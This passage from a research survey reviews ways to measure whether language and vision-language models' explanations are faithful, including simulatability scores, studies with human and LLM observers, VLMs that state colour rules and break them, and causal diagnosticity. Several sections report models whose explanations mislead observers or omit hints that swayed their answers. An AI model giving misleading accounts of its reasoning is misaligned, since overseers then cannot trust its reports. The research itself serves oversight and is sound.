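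Hase and colleagues do not treat leaking as a fault. By their test, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E leak, and about 97% of those in e-SNLI. They therefore keep the leaking explanations but calculate the gain separately for each group:

LAS₁ = average of (c_with − c_without) over the leaking explanations

LAS₀ = average of (c_with − c_without) over the other explanations

LAS = ½ × (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

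Here c is 1 if the observer predicts the answer correctly and 0 if not, and the subscript indicates whether the observer had the explanation.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, the observer predicts 60 answers correctly without the explanation and all 80 with it, so LAS₁ is 20/80 = 0.25. For the other 20, the observer predicts 12 correctly without the explanation and only 10 with it, so LAS₀ is −2/20 = −0.10. The raw gain across all 100 is 0.18, but LAS, the average of LAS₀ and LAS₁, is only 0.075.

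The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On a set of common-sense questions, Hase and colleagues compared a model trained to answer and then explain with a system that wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one. Given the explanations, T5 predicted 92.3% of the first model's answers and 88.5% of the second system's. But the first model's LAS was −1.3 percentage points, while the second system's was 10.3, not far below the 14.7 for human explanations.

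A drawback of giving the two groups equal weight is that if 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score. T5 was also an imperfect substitute for a person. When three of the researchers played the observer on 600 items, their judgements of which explanations leaked correlated at 0.53 with T5's, but the correlation for the gain on individual items was only 0.29. Crowdworkers' quality ratings had little relation to LAS, but they were higher when an explanation gave away the answer.

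### Predicting answers to new questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on follow-up questions, because an explanation can't state the answer to a question that nobody has asked yet. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation is false but still a good guide to the model's answers.

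An LLM writes several follow-up questions for each explanation. The observer then works out which answer the explanation implies, or says that it doesn't imply one. Chen and colleagues drop the follow-ups without an implied answer and calculate two scores from the rest:

Precision = follow-ups where the implied answer matches the model's answer / all remaining follow-ups

Generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining follow-ups

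Precision measures whether the explanation leads to correct predictions, and generality measures how wide a range of questions it applies to. For example, "Humans do not eat meat" applies to a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not eat pork".

In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. When asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered no. On a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the explanation came before or after the answer.

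To check that the test can detect a bad explanation, Chen and colleagues made the models justify answers they had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Precision had almost no correlation with people's ratings of plausibility (0.01 to 0.02), although the raters agreed with each other moderately well. So training a model to write explanations that people like may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

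The rule about implied answers causes a problem in the cup example. "Steam is rising from the cup" does not strictly imply anything about a photo without steam, since the model's answer might also have depended on other things. A strict observer would drop that photo, although it would be the most informative one. Precision also has no baseline. An observer who had seen only the model's first answer might have predicted many later ones correctly.

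### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues add the baseline. Their observer sees the original question, the model's answer and a similar new question, and predicts the new answer with and without the explanation. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

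If the observer's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanations misled the observer. A rise from 0.95 to 0.965 also gives 0.30, so a few predictions can change the score a lot when the baseline is high.

The choice of new questions determines what NSG measures. If the model gives the same answer to nearly all of them, an observer can do well by repeating the first answer. If the questions are too different from the original, the observer needs to know what the model believes about other things. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, a model compares weights to decide that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. Its explanation gives an observer little help in predicting whether it thinks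 a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

Mayne and colleagues took their questions from seven tables of data, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. A program turned each row into a short description that called for one of two answers. For each description, they chose another from the same table that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Using existing entries avoided the implausible combinations of features that an LLM can invent. They also balanced the correct answers across the new questions.

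A new question that changes a feature cited in the explanation tests whether that reason mattered, while one that changes an unmentioned feature tests whether the explanation left out something important. The average therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the table supplies. It measures how the model responds to small, realistic changes, not to unusual cases, although the conclusions held when Mayne and colleagues varied the number of differences allowed.

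They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. Five LLMs, including some of the 18, served as observers. Every model's explanations improved the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Averaged over the models, NSG was lowest for the moral dilemmas (6.0%) and highest for predicting diabetes (42.8%).

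No observer could achieve a perfect score, because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues calculated that an observer who always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so this randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

### Whether the model knows something that an outsider doesn't

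A sensible explanation might help the observer predict a model's answers even if a different model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, outside explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
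| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations improved predictions of its answers more than an outside model's explanations did, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The differences are statistically clear but small. The outside explanations gave 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the gain came from information that another capable model could supply, such as which symptoms usually indicate heart disease. Only the rest of the gain is evidence that explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them.

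The averages also hide some bad failures. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the new question changed a person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their sex or race. Mayne and colleagues therefore suspect that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant features, rather than hiding a social bias.

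### People and language models as observers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared people with LLMs on the same kind of yes-or-no questions Chen and colleagues used. The people received 50 questions answered by GPT-4, each with seven follow-ups, and were asked to predict GPT-4's answers rather than give their own. Explanations made both people and LLMs more accurate, and the people's written reasons suggested that they had used the explanations.

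Post-hoc explanations raised accuracy by 31.5 percentage points for the weaker of two LLM observers and by 15.6 points for the stronger one, which was already more accurate without them. Chains of thought gave almost the same results. These gains may be inflated because the observers could say that the answer to a follow-up was impossible to infer. An explanation that only made an observer more willing to guess would therefore raise overall accuracy.

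The gains also depended on the type of follow-up question. Hong and Roth wrote follow-up questions by replacing key words, changing quantities such as "all" to "some", reversing an assumption or adding background facts. Replacing words often produced the largest gains for the weaker observer, while changing quantities was among the best methods for the stronger one. A figure for how much an explanation helps therefore means little without a description of the observer and the questions.

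An LLM observer may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had LLMs predict how text classifiers would label items such as film reviews and short biographies. The classifiers had mislabelled half of the test items, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, LLMs given only the names of the possible labels scored above 0.7. They apparently made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers, and adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

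In one comparison, the classifier had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method's explanation for "dentist" listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another's listed words such as "scholarship" and "professor". The observer's average score was 0.712 with either method.

Replacing the labels with neutral names such as "Class 1" stops the observer from solving the task directly, but it brings back leaking. With neutral names, the best-scoring explanation only revealed the original name of each class. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a control, testing more items that the classifier gets wrong, and using several observers.

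Telling the observer to predict the other model's behaviour, and not to answer the question itself, does not reliably solve the problem. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which adopts NSG, includes a prompt with this instruction. But when Poché and colleagues told their observer to simulate the classifier, its score generally fell. This does not undermine the positive gains that Mayne and colleagues found, since their observers could use the same shortcut with and without explanations. However, a gain near zero is ambiguous, because either the explanation or the observer could be the cause.

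### Written reasons against highlighted evidence

A prediction test can compare different kinds of explanation on one scale. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared models' own explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of a text that most influenced an answer. They put the attributions into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the relevant text. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The table gives the range of gains across the three models.

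| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by an LLM | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The post-hoc explanations read like ordinary prose but helped less than a quoted sentence in a rigid template. Rewriting the attributions more fluently did not make them more useful either. Single words were nearly useless, probably because they lacked context.

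Chains of thought did best, but much of their advantage was not specific to the model that wrote them. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2. Mayne and colleagues found a similar result with outside explanations. The second question was also a random one about the same passage rather than a small change to the first, so an explanation can score well by revealing how a model reads the passage in general.

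### VLMs that state a rule and break it

All the large studies of prediction on new questions use text. Visual studies are smaller and test only parts of the method. In an early one, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), people predicted a visual question-answering model's answers and failures better than chance, and they improved after practice with the model. The kinds of explanation available at the time did not help them. In the later comparison by He and colleagues, simulatability was only a weak signal of whether a VLM's answer was correct.

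In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) removed the need for an observer to interpret the explanation. They asked VLMs how much of an object must be a certain colour for the object to count as that colour. They also showed the VLMs line drawings with a known share of the area coloured in and asked what colour the object was. If a model states a threshold of 50% and an apple is 20% red, its rule implies the answer "white", which a program can compare with the model's actual answer.

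The researchers made about 20,000 images from 220 drawings of objects and 25 of plain shapes. The objects appeared in their usual colour (e.g. a red apple) or an unusual one (e.g. a blue strawberry). The table shows how far each VLM's answers departed from its rule, in percentage points averaged over all levels of colouring, so lower is better.

| VLM | Usual colour | Unusual colour | Plain shape |
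|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.2 | 31.1 | 23.4 |

Nemitz and colleagues also report that GPT-5-mini broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects in their usual colour. That figure seems to cover only the levels of colouring at which it broke the rule most often, since the average is much lower. In one response, GPT-5-mini gave a threshold of 50% and described the apple as "predominantly white", but still answered "red". Four of the five VLMs named a colour for 15% to 25% of the objects that had no colour at all, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

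The models followed their rules best for plain shapes, which have no usual colour. This suggests that knowledge of the object interfered with following the rule. The drawings of objects also contained more black lines than the shapes, but when the researchers compared images with similar amounts of ink and colour, the models were still 5 to 32 points less faithful on objects in their usual colour. Errors in judging how much of the object was coloured may explain some of the violations. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the coloured area accurately, but the other three models tended to overestimate it.

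The paper's title overstates how well humans follow their rules. The 173 participants set an average threshold of 60% if asked before seeing the images and 52% if asked afterwards, but they began to name the colour at about 33% and 26%, respectively. Nemitz and colleagues attribute the gap to people's known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured. They report faithfulness above 80% for people, but only when they replace the stated threshold with one inferred from the same people's answers. The more convincing contrast is that people behaved alike for objects and shapes, while the VLMs did not.

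When a VLM stated its rule with an image in view, it gave a higher threshold the more colour the image contained. For Qwen3.5-9B and objects in their usual colour, the threshold rose from 30% to over 60%. It hardly changed when the model had to state the rule before seeing an image. A rule that changes with each image is of little use for predicting the model's next answer, even if the model always follows it.

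### The cup, and what a full visual version would require

Suppose a tester collects 100 photos, each differing from the original cup photo in one or two ways. Some have no steam, some have ice in the cup, and others have a different cup or table. An observer who knows only that the VLM answered "Yes" to the original photo correctly predicts 70 of its answers to the new photos. With the explanation "Steam is rising from the cup", the observer correctly predicts 79, so NSG is 0.30.

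Now take the VLM that answers "Yes" whenever it sees a cup. Without the explanation, the observer guesses "Yes" for 95 photos and is right about all 95. With the explanation about steam, the observer switches to "No" for many photos without steam, and only 60 predictions are correct. NSG is (0.60 − 0.95) / 0.05 = −7. The test has exposed the false explanation, but the score can be this extreme because NSG has a maximum of 1 and no fixed minimum, so the tester should publish both accuracies next to it.

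The photos would be the hardest part to obtain. A program can count how many features differ between two rows of a table, but a photo doesn't come with a list of features. The tester could use computer-drawn scenes with a record of every object, pay people to label real photos, or alter photos with an image editor, as Ding and colleagues did. Edited photos would bring back the problem of changes that the VLM doesn't detect, so the tester would again have to check separately whether it detects any steam.

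The tester would also have to decide what to show the observer. An LLM observer that receives the new photo can work out whether the drink is hot without using the explanation, which is the shortcut that Poché and colleagues found, so the set should include many photos that the VLM gets wrong. Giving the observer a written description instead would make the shortcut harder, but whoever writes the description might leave out the coffee machine that determined the VLM's answer. The tester would also need an explanation from another VLM as a control, to show how much of the gain any sensible description of the photo would produce.

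Open-ended answers need a different score, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a photo description. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into separate points and checked how many held for the new output. For summaries of news articles, 81% to 89% did. For medical suggestions, only 51% to 59% did, and the LLM that split the explanations made mistakes in many of them. A VLM's claim that it mentions every person in a photo would be easy to check this way, but a medical explanation of an X-ray would probably cause the same difficulties as the medical suggestions.

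## Testing the measures themselves

Suppose one measure scores the explanation "Steam is rising from the cup" at 0.9 and another scores it at 0.2. To tell which is right, a researcher would need to know what led the model to its answer, and no readable record of that exists. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that the field therefore has no gold-standard measure of faithfulness, only proxies.

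Researchers have to test these proxies indirectly. They compare a measure's scores with people's judgments, or try the measure on explanations deliberately made faithful or unfaithful. They also build tasks for which they know the reasoning a model must use, and check whether different measures agree.

### What people can and cannot judge

Most validation relies on human agreement. For example, the two people who checked EDCT usually gave the same verdict as its LLM judge. They could tell whether "Yes" still made sense after the editor had removed the steam, but not whether the steam had influenced the original answer.

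Two VLMs might both answer "Yes" and explain, "Steam is rising from the cup." When the editor replaces the steam with ice cubes, both answer "No" and cite the ice. The first model's original answer relied on the steam. The second model's relied on the coffee cup, but the ice had more influence than the cup on its new answer. Because the two models produced identical text, a careful annotator has to give them the same marks, and so does the LLM judge. The annotator and the judge would agree perfectly, although the second model's original explanation was unfaithful.

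Wang and colleagues make the general argument that human judgements of faithfulness "may be methodologically unsound", however convincing they seem. Such judgements assume that people can tell whether a chain of thought represents the model's internal reasoning, but a modern language model produces its answer through interactions among billions of parameters, which nobody has the tools or theory to trace. Jacovi and Goldberg had already rejected such judgements, but the newer argument depends on current knowledge and would weaken if researchers learned to trace a model's computations reliably.

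People can still judge whether steam is visible, whether an edit worked and whether an answer fits the edited photo. If an automatic judge's answers match theirs on these points, it applies the scoring rules much as people would. Any measure that uses a judge needs this check, because a judge that misreads the explanation or the photo will produce wrong scores even if the rest of the method is sound.

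The scorer that agrees most with people is not always the best one, even on errors that people can see. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines labels for whole responses, where the strict rule is that one bad sentence makes the response unfaithful. People's overall labels resembled the average of the sentence scores more than the lowest score. This held for all five LLM judges on two benchmarks and for three of the five on two others. If nine of ten sentences are right, the average is 0.9 and the strict score is 0, so a scorer that averages can match people better than one that applies the rule correctly. The same bias could affect Visual Fidelity, which averages over an explanation's claims, although the labels in this paper do not concern a model's reasons.

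Human labels are also scarce. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a benchmark in which people had marked only 340 chains of thought as unfaithful, 221 of them from the two models under study. The researchers had to produce unfaithful reasoning themselves to get more examples.

### Giving two models different reasons for the same answer

In one test, a model either solved a mathematics problem step by step or was given the correct answer and told to justify it. Both texts ended in the same correct answer, so a detector could not use correctness as a clue. Detectors trained on the models' internal activations found a difference in all seven models. Detectors that used only surface features of the text stayed near chance for five of the seven, which suggests that a genuine solution and a later justification can look much alike. However, a model that has been given the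 answer may still work through the problem while justifying it, so some of the "unfaithful" labels could be wrong.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to control the reason behind a model's answer. Their framework, Causal Diagnosticity, changes the facts a language model relies on. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one version of the model is changed to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons, so the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

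A measure scores both explanations for the same version of the model. Its diagnosticity is how often the faithful one gets the higher score:

D = (1/N) × Σᵢ dᵢ

dᵢ = 1 if F(faithfulᵢ) > F(unfaithfulᵢ), 0.5 if the two scores are equal, and 0 otherwise

F is the measure under test and N is the number of pairs. Random scoring would give 0.5.

In the cup example, a tester could tell one copy of a VLM that a café serves hot drinks only in red cups, and another copy that it serves them only on saucers. The photo shows a red cup on a saucer. Both copies should answer "Yes", but "The cup is red" is a faithful explanation only for the first copy. If a measure gives the faithful explanation a higher score in six of ten such pairs, an equal score in two and a lower score in two, its diagnosticity is (6 + 1) / 10 = 0.70, because each tie counts as half.

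Zaman and Srivastava used four text-only tasks:

- FactCheck asks yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- Analogy asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with a country. One version has Paris as the capital of France, and the other has it only as a French city.
- Object Counting asks, for example, how many of "apple, dog, grape" are fruit. One version counts the apple and the grape, and the other counts the dog and the grape.
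- Multi-hop combines several facts, as in whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. Eastwood has seven in both versions, while Baldwin has three in one and four in the other.

In the main experiments, the researchers made the changes by putting the new facts into the prompt. They also wrote the explanations to fit those facts, because a model's own explanation might not mention them. The final conference paper covers six measures. CC-SHAP appears twice in the results because it works for explanations written before or after the answer. Each cell shows diagnosticity to two decimal places, first for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma 2 9B.

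| Measure | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Replacing it with filler | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
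| Inserting a mistake | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |

The filler test did best overall and beat chance on every task with both models. Many of the other scores are close to 0.5, and some are well below it. Even the filler test only ranks two explanations and does not give a cut-off below which an explanation counts as unfaithful.

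### Ties, and what the pairs can show

How ties are scored greatly affects the results. In an earlier version of their paper, Zaman and Srivastava gave no credit for a tie, and simulatability scored between 0.005 and 0.077. The later version gives half a point per tie, and simulatability scores about 0.5. If the underlying comparisons did not change between versions, 86% to 99% of the pairs were ties, so the low scores did not mean that the measure almost always ranked the unfaithful explanation higher.

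The design makes these ties almost inevitable, because the observer had to predict the answer that came with the explanation, and both explanations in a pair support the same answer. The observer predicts "No" whether told that Rihanna is a researcher or a lawyer. The result is therefore not evidence against tests that use new questions, such as the one by Mayne and colleagues. An observer who had to predict the answer to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" would find one explanation much more helpful than the other.

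Other yes-or-no scores tie often too. With Qwen on FactCheck, the filler test scored 0.500 when it recorded only whether the answer changed and 0.828 when it recorded the fall in the answer's probability. This supports Siegel and colleagues' argument for using probabilities.

Ties don't explain every difference between the two versions of the paper. For Gemma on FactCheck, the filler test's score rose from 0.280 to 0.893. Paraphrasing, which the earlier version named as the most reliable measure, came fifth out of seven in the final ranking. Zaman and Srivastava note that the results depend heavily on whether a measure counts only a fall in probability or any change, which may explain part of these differences. A ranking that changes so much with such details is a weak basis for choosing one measure.

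The framework also assumes that the edited model uses the new fact. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava compared the probabilities that the edited model assigned to the explanations in each pair, since a model that uses the new fact should assign the faithful explanation a higher probability. The edited model did so for nearly all FactCheck pairs but fewer than half of the Analogy pairs, where the new facts conflicted with well-known capitals. Zaman and Srivastava call the Analogy results unreliable, so the wide spread of CC-SHAP scores there means little.

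On FactCheck, choosing the less surprising explanation would identify the faithful one almost every time, more often than any of the measures did, even though this method does not examine how the model reached its answer. The pairs therefore test whether a measure can recognize which explanation matches the planted fact, and a measure that passes might still miss subtler unfaithfulness.

The framework cannot test several of the measures used for VLMs. It supplies the explanations, so it cannot be used for methods such as EDCT and the planted-cue tests, which need the model to write a new explanation after an edit. It also needs a score for each explanation, which rules out correlations calculated over a whole dataset. Both models in the main results are text-only and fairly small, so the table is at best indirect evidence about VLMs.

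*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested its measures on two models, one of which the researchers expected to be more faithful than the other. All of the measures found a statistically significant difference between the models, but one ranked them in the reverse of the expected order. A measure therefore has to be checked for whether it ranks models correctly, as well as whether it can tell them apart. The expected order came from labels of what the models had put into words, so this check depends on the accuracy of those labels.

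### A grid where the required reasoning is known

With pictures, researchers can control both the evidence and the reasoning by drawing the scenes themselves. The CLEVR-X references came from such scenes, but they described a program rather than the neural network under test. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) try to address this by training two models with the same architecture to answer in different ways.

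Each picture is a grid of coloured shapes, and a typical question is "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The answer depends only on the red squares and the blue circle. Replacing any other shape with one that is also irrelevant cannot change the answer, so an explanation that gives weight to those shapes is wrong about what the question requires.

A model could also ignore the position and count every red square. Belsare and colleagues made one dataset in which this shortcut fails and another in which it works:

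| Dataset | Red squares left of the circle | Red squares elsewhere | Correct answer | Answer from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut fails | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut works | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Belsare and colleagues trained one model on each dataset, and each reached near-perfect accuracy on its own dataset. A good explanation method should show that the first model uses the blue circle and the words "left of", while the second uses only the red squares. The researchers found that widely used methods failed to distinguish the two models.

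They tested attribution methods, which give weights to parts of the image and the question. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to written explanations or the measures that score them, but it is a reason for caution about measures that depend on attribution.

The proof covers only what the question requires, so what a trained model uses must still be inferred. That inference is fairly strong for the first model, because the known shortcuts would give it wrong answers. It is weaker for the second, because correct spatial reasoning also works on its data, so Belsare and colleagues guided the training as well as the data. Running the second model on the first dataset would be a useful check, since a model that uses the shortcut should count too many squares there.

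The same pair of models could test measures that score prose explanations. "I counted the red squares to the left of the blue circle" would be faithful only for the first model, and "I counted all the red squares" only for the second, so a sound measure should rank the two explanations in the opposite order when the tester switches models. The tester could also add a red square to the right of the circle without an image editor, which should change only the second model's answer. A measure that failed on these grids would be hard to trust, though one that succeeded might still fail on photographs, where the relevant evidence is harder to separate from the rest of the scene.

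### When measures disagree

Without constructed cases, researchers can at least compare measures with one another. Parcalabescu and Frank did this for text-only models and found that tests which edit the input gave scores from 0% to 100% faithful on the same models and data. They blame several sources of error. Some tests have to judge meaning, which is partly subjective and hard to automate. Others search for an edit that reveals an unfaithful explanation, so a longer search makes the model look less faithful.

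Trying more insertions can greatly increase the measured rate of unfaithfulness. Suppose each inserted word has a 2% chance of changing the answer without appearing in the explanation. After one attempt, 2% of explanations count as unfaithful. After 50 independent attempts, about 64% do (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), although the model is the same.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces such conflicts to three choices: what a measure compares the original input with, how it assesses each comparison, and how it combines the results. In the cup example, if the model answers "Yes" to any cup and cites steam, removing the whole photo will probably change the answer, but erasing only the steam will not. One measure may record whether the answer changes and another how far its probability moves. If an explanation passes nine of ten edits, a measure that averages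 the results gives it 0.9, while one that requires every edit to pass gives it 0. Conflicting results can therefore all be correct, because the measures test slightly different things.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, compared measures by training models to do well on them. If two measures track the same property, training for one should raise the other. They sampled several chains of thought per question, ranked them with one measure, trained the model on the best (in some runs against the worst) and calculated

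δ = score on another measure after training − score on that measure before training

The study used three open-weight models, two text-only datasets and the same four ways of altering the reasoning as Lanham and colleagues. Training for one of these tests raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons (63%) on one dataset and 51 of 72 (71%) on the other, compared with about 50% expected if training had no systematic effect. The tests overlap, but far too little to be interchangeable. One pair that conflicted was inserting a mistake and paraphrasing. This is not surprising, because a changed answer counts as faithful in the first test and unfaithful in the second, so a model that reacts to every alteration would do well on one and badly on the other.

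Sun and colleagues also tried a measure that removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's parameters and checks whether the answer changes. Training models to score well on this measure raised their scores on the other kinds of test in 24 of 30 comparisons on one dataset and 23 of 25 on the other, so they recommend it as the more reliable training target. However, scores that rise together may share a flaw. The gains common to the text-altering tests mostly came from a closer match between the reasoning and the final answer, which a model can achieve without revealing what drove the answer.

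Wang and colleagues looked for agreement with a measure of the model's internal computation. They ran a model once with its chain of thought and once without it, and identified internal features that were active both times. They then removed these features from the run without reasoning and measured

Δp = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

A large fall suggests that features shared with the chain of thought also support the direct answer. Removing the same number of other features, as a control, had much less effect. This shows that the shared features matter to the answer, which is more than most measures have established, but it does not show that the written reasoning describes those features.

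On one model and one dataset, Δp correlated at about 0.10 with the text-altering tests and 0.25 with the test that removes knowledge from the parameters. Its correlation with a third measure, CIE, was 0.30. Wang and colleagues define CIE so that a higher score means less faithfulness, so unless they reversed its sign, this positive correlation indicates that Δp and CIE disagree.

They consider the weak correlations unsurprising because the measures test different aspects of faithfulness. That may be right, but the correlations would also be weak if the measures were mostly noise. Telling the two explanations apart would require cases with a known answer.

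Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two faithfulness measures to choose which of a model's own explanations to include in its prompt as worked examples. The measures often disagreed, so the choice of measure affected which examples were selected and how much they helped. Choosing the most faithful explanations raised performance slightly on average, but lowered it for some combinations of measure, task and model.

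A conflict between tests can also show that a verdict goes too far. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) applied the filler test to chains of thought that a hint test had classified as unfaithful because they did not mention the hint. In the barista example, a model may fail to mention the remark, which the hint test detects, and still depend on the sentence "The cup looks cold" to reach "No", which the filler test detects. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that failing to mention the hint does not by itself prove a chain unfaithful, and they advise against relying on hint tests alone.

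### Self-consistency and the case for prediction

Parcalabescu and Frank raise the more basic objection that tests comparing answers before and after an edit establish only self-consistency. These tests don't measure how the model works, and a model could generate a reasonable explanation and behave in line with it for other reasons.

Wang and colleagues compared Δp, which measures causal effect, with how similar a model's internal features were with and without the chain of thought. High similarity, which they treat as self-consistency, made a large causal effect only 8% more likely than it was overall. Outputs and features can agree even when what they share contributes little to the answer.

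Measuring internal computation does not fully solve the problem either. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, present another such measure as an improvement, partly because it avoids the unnatural inputs that can distort other tests. But these methods require access to a model's internals, which companies often withhold, and someone has to connect the internal features to the words. Wang and colleagues found that features with a strong effect on the answer did not always appear in the chain of thought, and do not claim to have settled what faithfulness is.

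One reply to the objection is that agreement between an explanation and later behaviour is valuable in itself. A person who uses a VLM often wants to know what it will do with the next photo. An explanation that helps them predict this is useful whether or not it matches the model's internal computation. Predictions are also easy to check, unlike claims about that computation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, presents prediction tests as a response to the lack of correct explanations for comparison.

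The reply is strongest when the tests cover a wide range of inputs. In the earlier example, the model cites steam but reacts to any pale blur. Erasing the steam does not reveal this, but a photo of a cold drink in front of a white curtain would reveal it, because the explanation implies "No" and the model answers "Yes". Each additional kind of photo leaves fewer ways for an explanation to predict the model's behaviour and still be wrong about its cause.

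No finite set of photos removes the gap, though, and it matters most on unusual inputs that nobody tested. A developer who wants to repair the model needs to know about the blur, even if "steam" predicts 99 answers out of 100. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations by other models gave most of the same gain, so an explanation can improve predictions without drawing on knowledge of the model's own reasoning. Prediction tests are therefore a reasonable way to decide whether an explanation is useful, but a high score is weaker evidence about what happened inside the model.

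### Three explanations that should not score well

A simple way to test any measure is to score explanations with an obvious fault. Suppose a VLM answers "Yes" because it sees a cup, and the human reference is "The coffee has just been poured." The table compares a vague explanation, one that repeats the answer, and one that copies the reference. The entries are this report's own analysis, based on the measures' definitions and not on an experiment.

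| Measure | "Something in the photo suggests it" | "The drink is hot" | "The coffee has just been poured" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word match with the reference (BLEU-4) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Visual Fidelity | No claim to check | Probably no claim to check | Uncertain, as a still photo can hardly confirm it |
| Contrastiveness | About 0.5 | About 0.5 if masking removes the answer, otherwise near 1 | High |
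| Editing the cited evidence (EDCT) | Nothing specific to edit | Nothing specific to edit | Low if "Yes" survives an edit that should change it |
| Removing the cup (vCT) | 0, as it does not mention the cup | 0 | 0 |
| CC-SHAP | Wording alone does not determine it | Wording alone does not determine it | Wording alone does not determine it |
| Admitting a planted cue that changed the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
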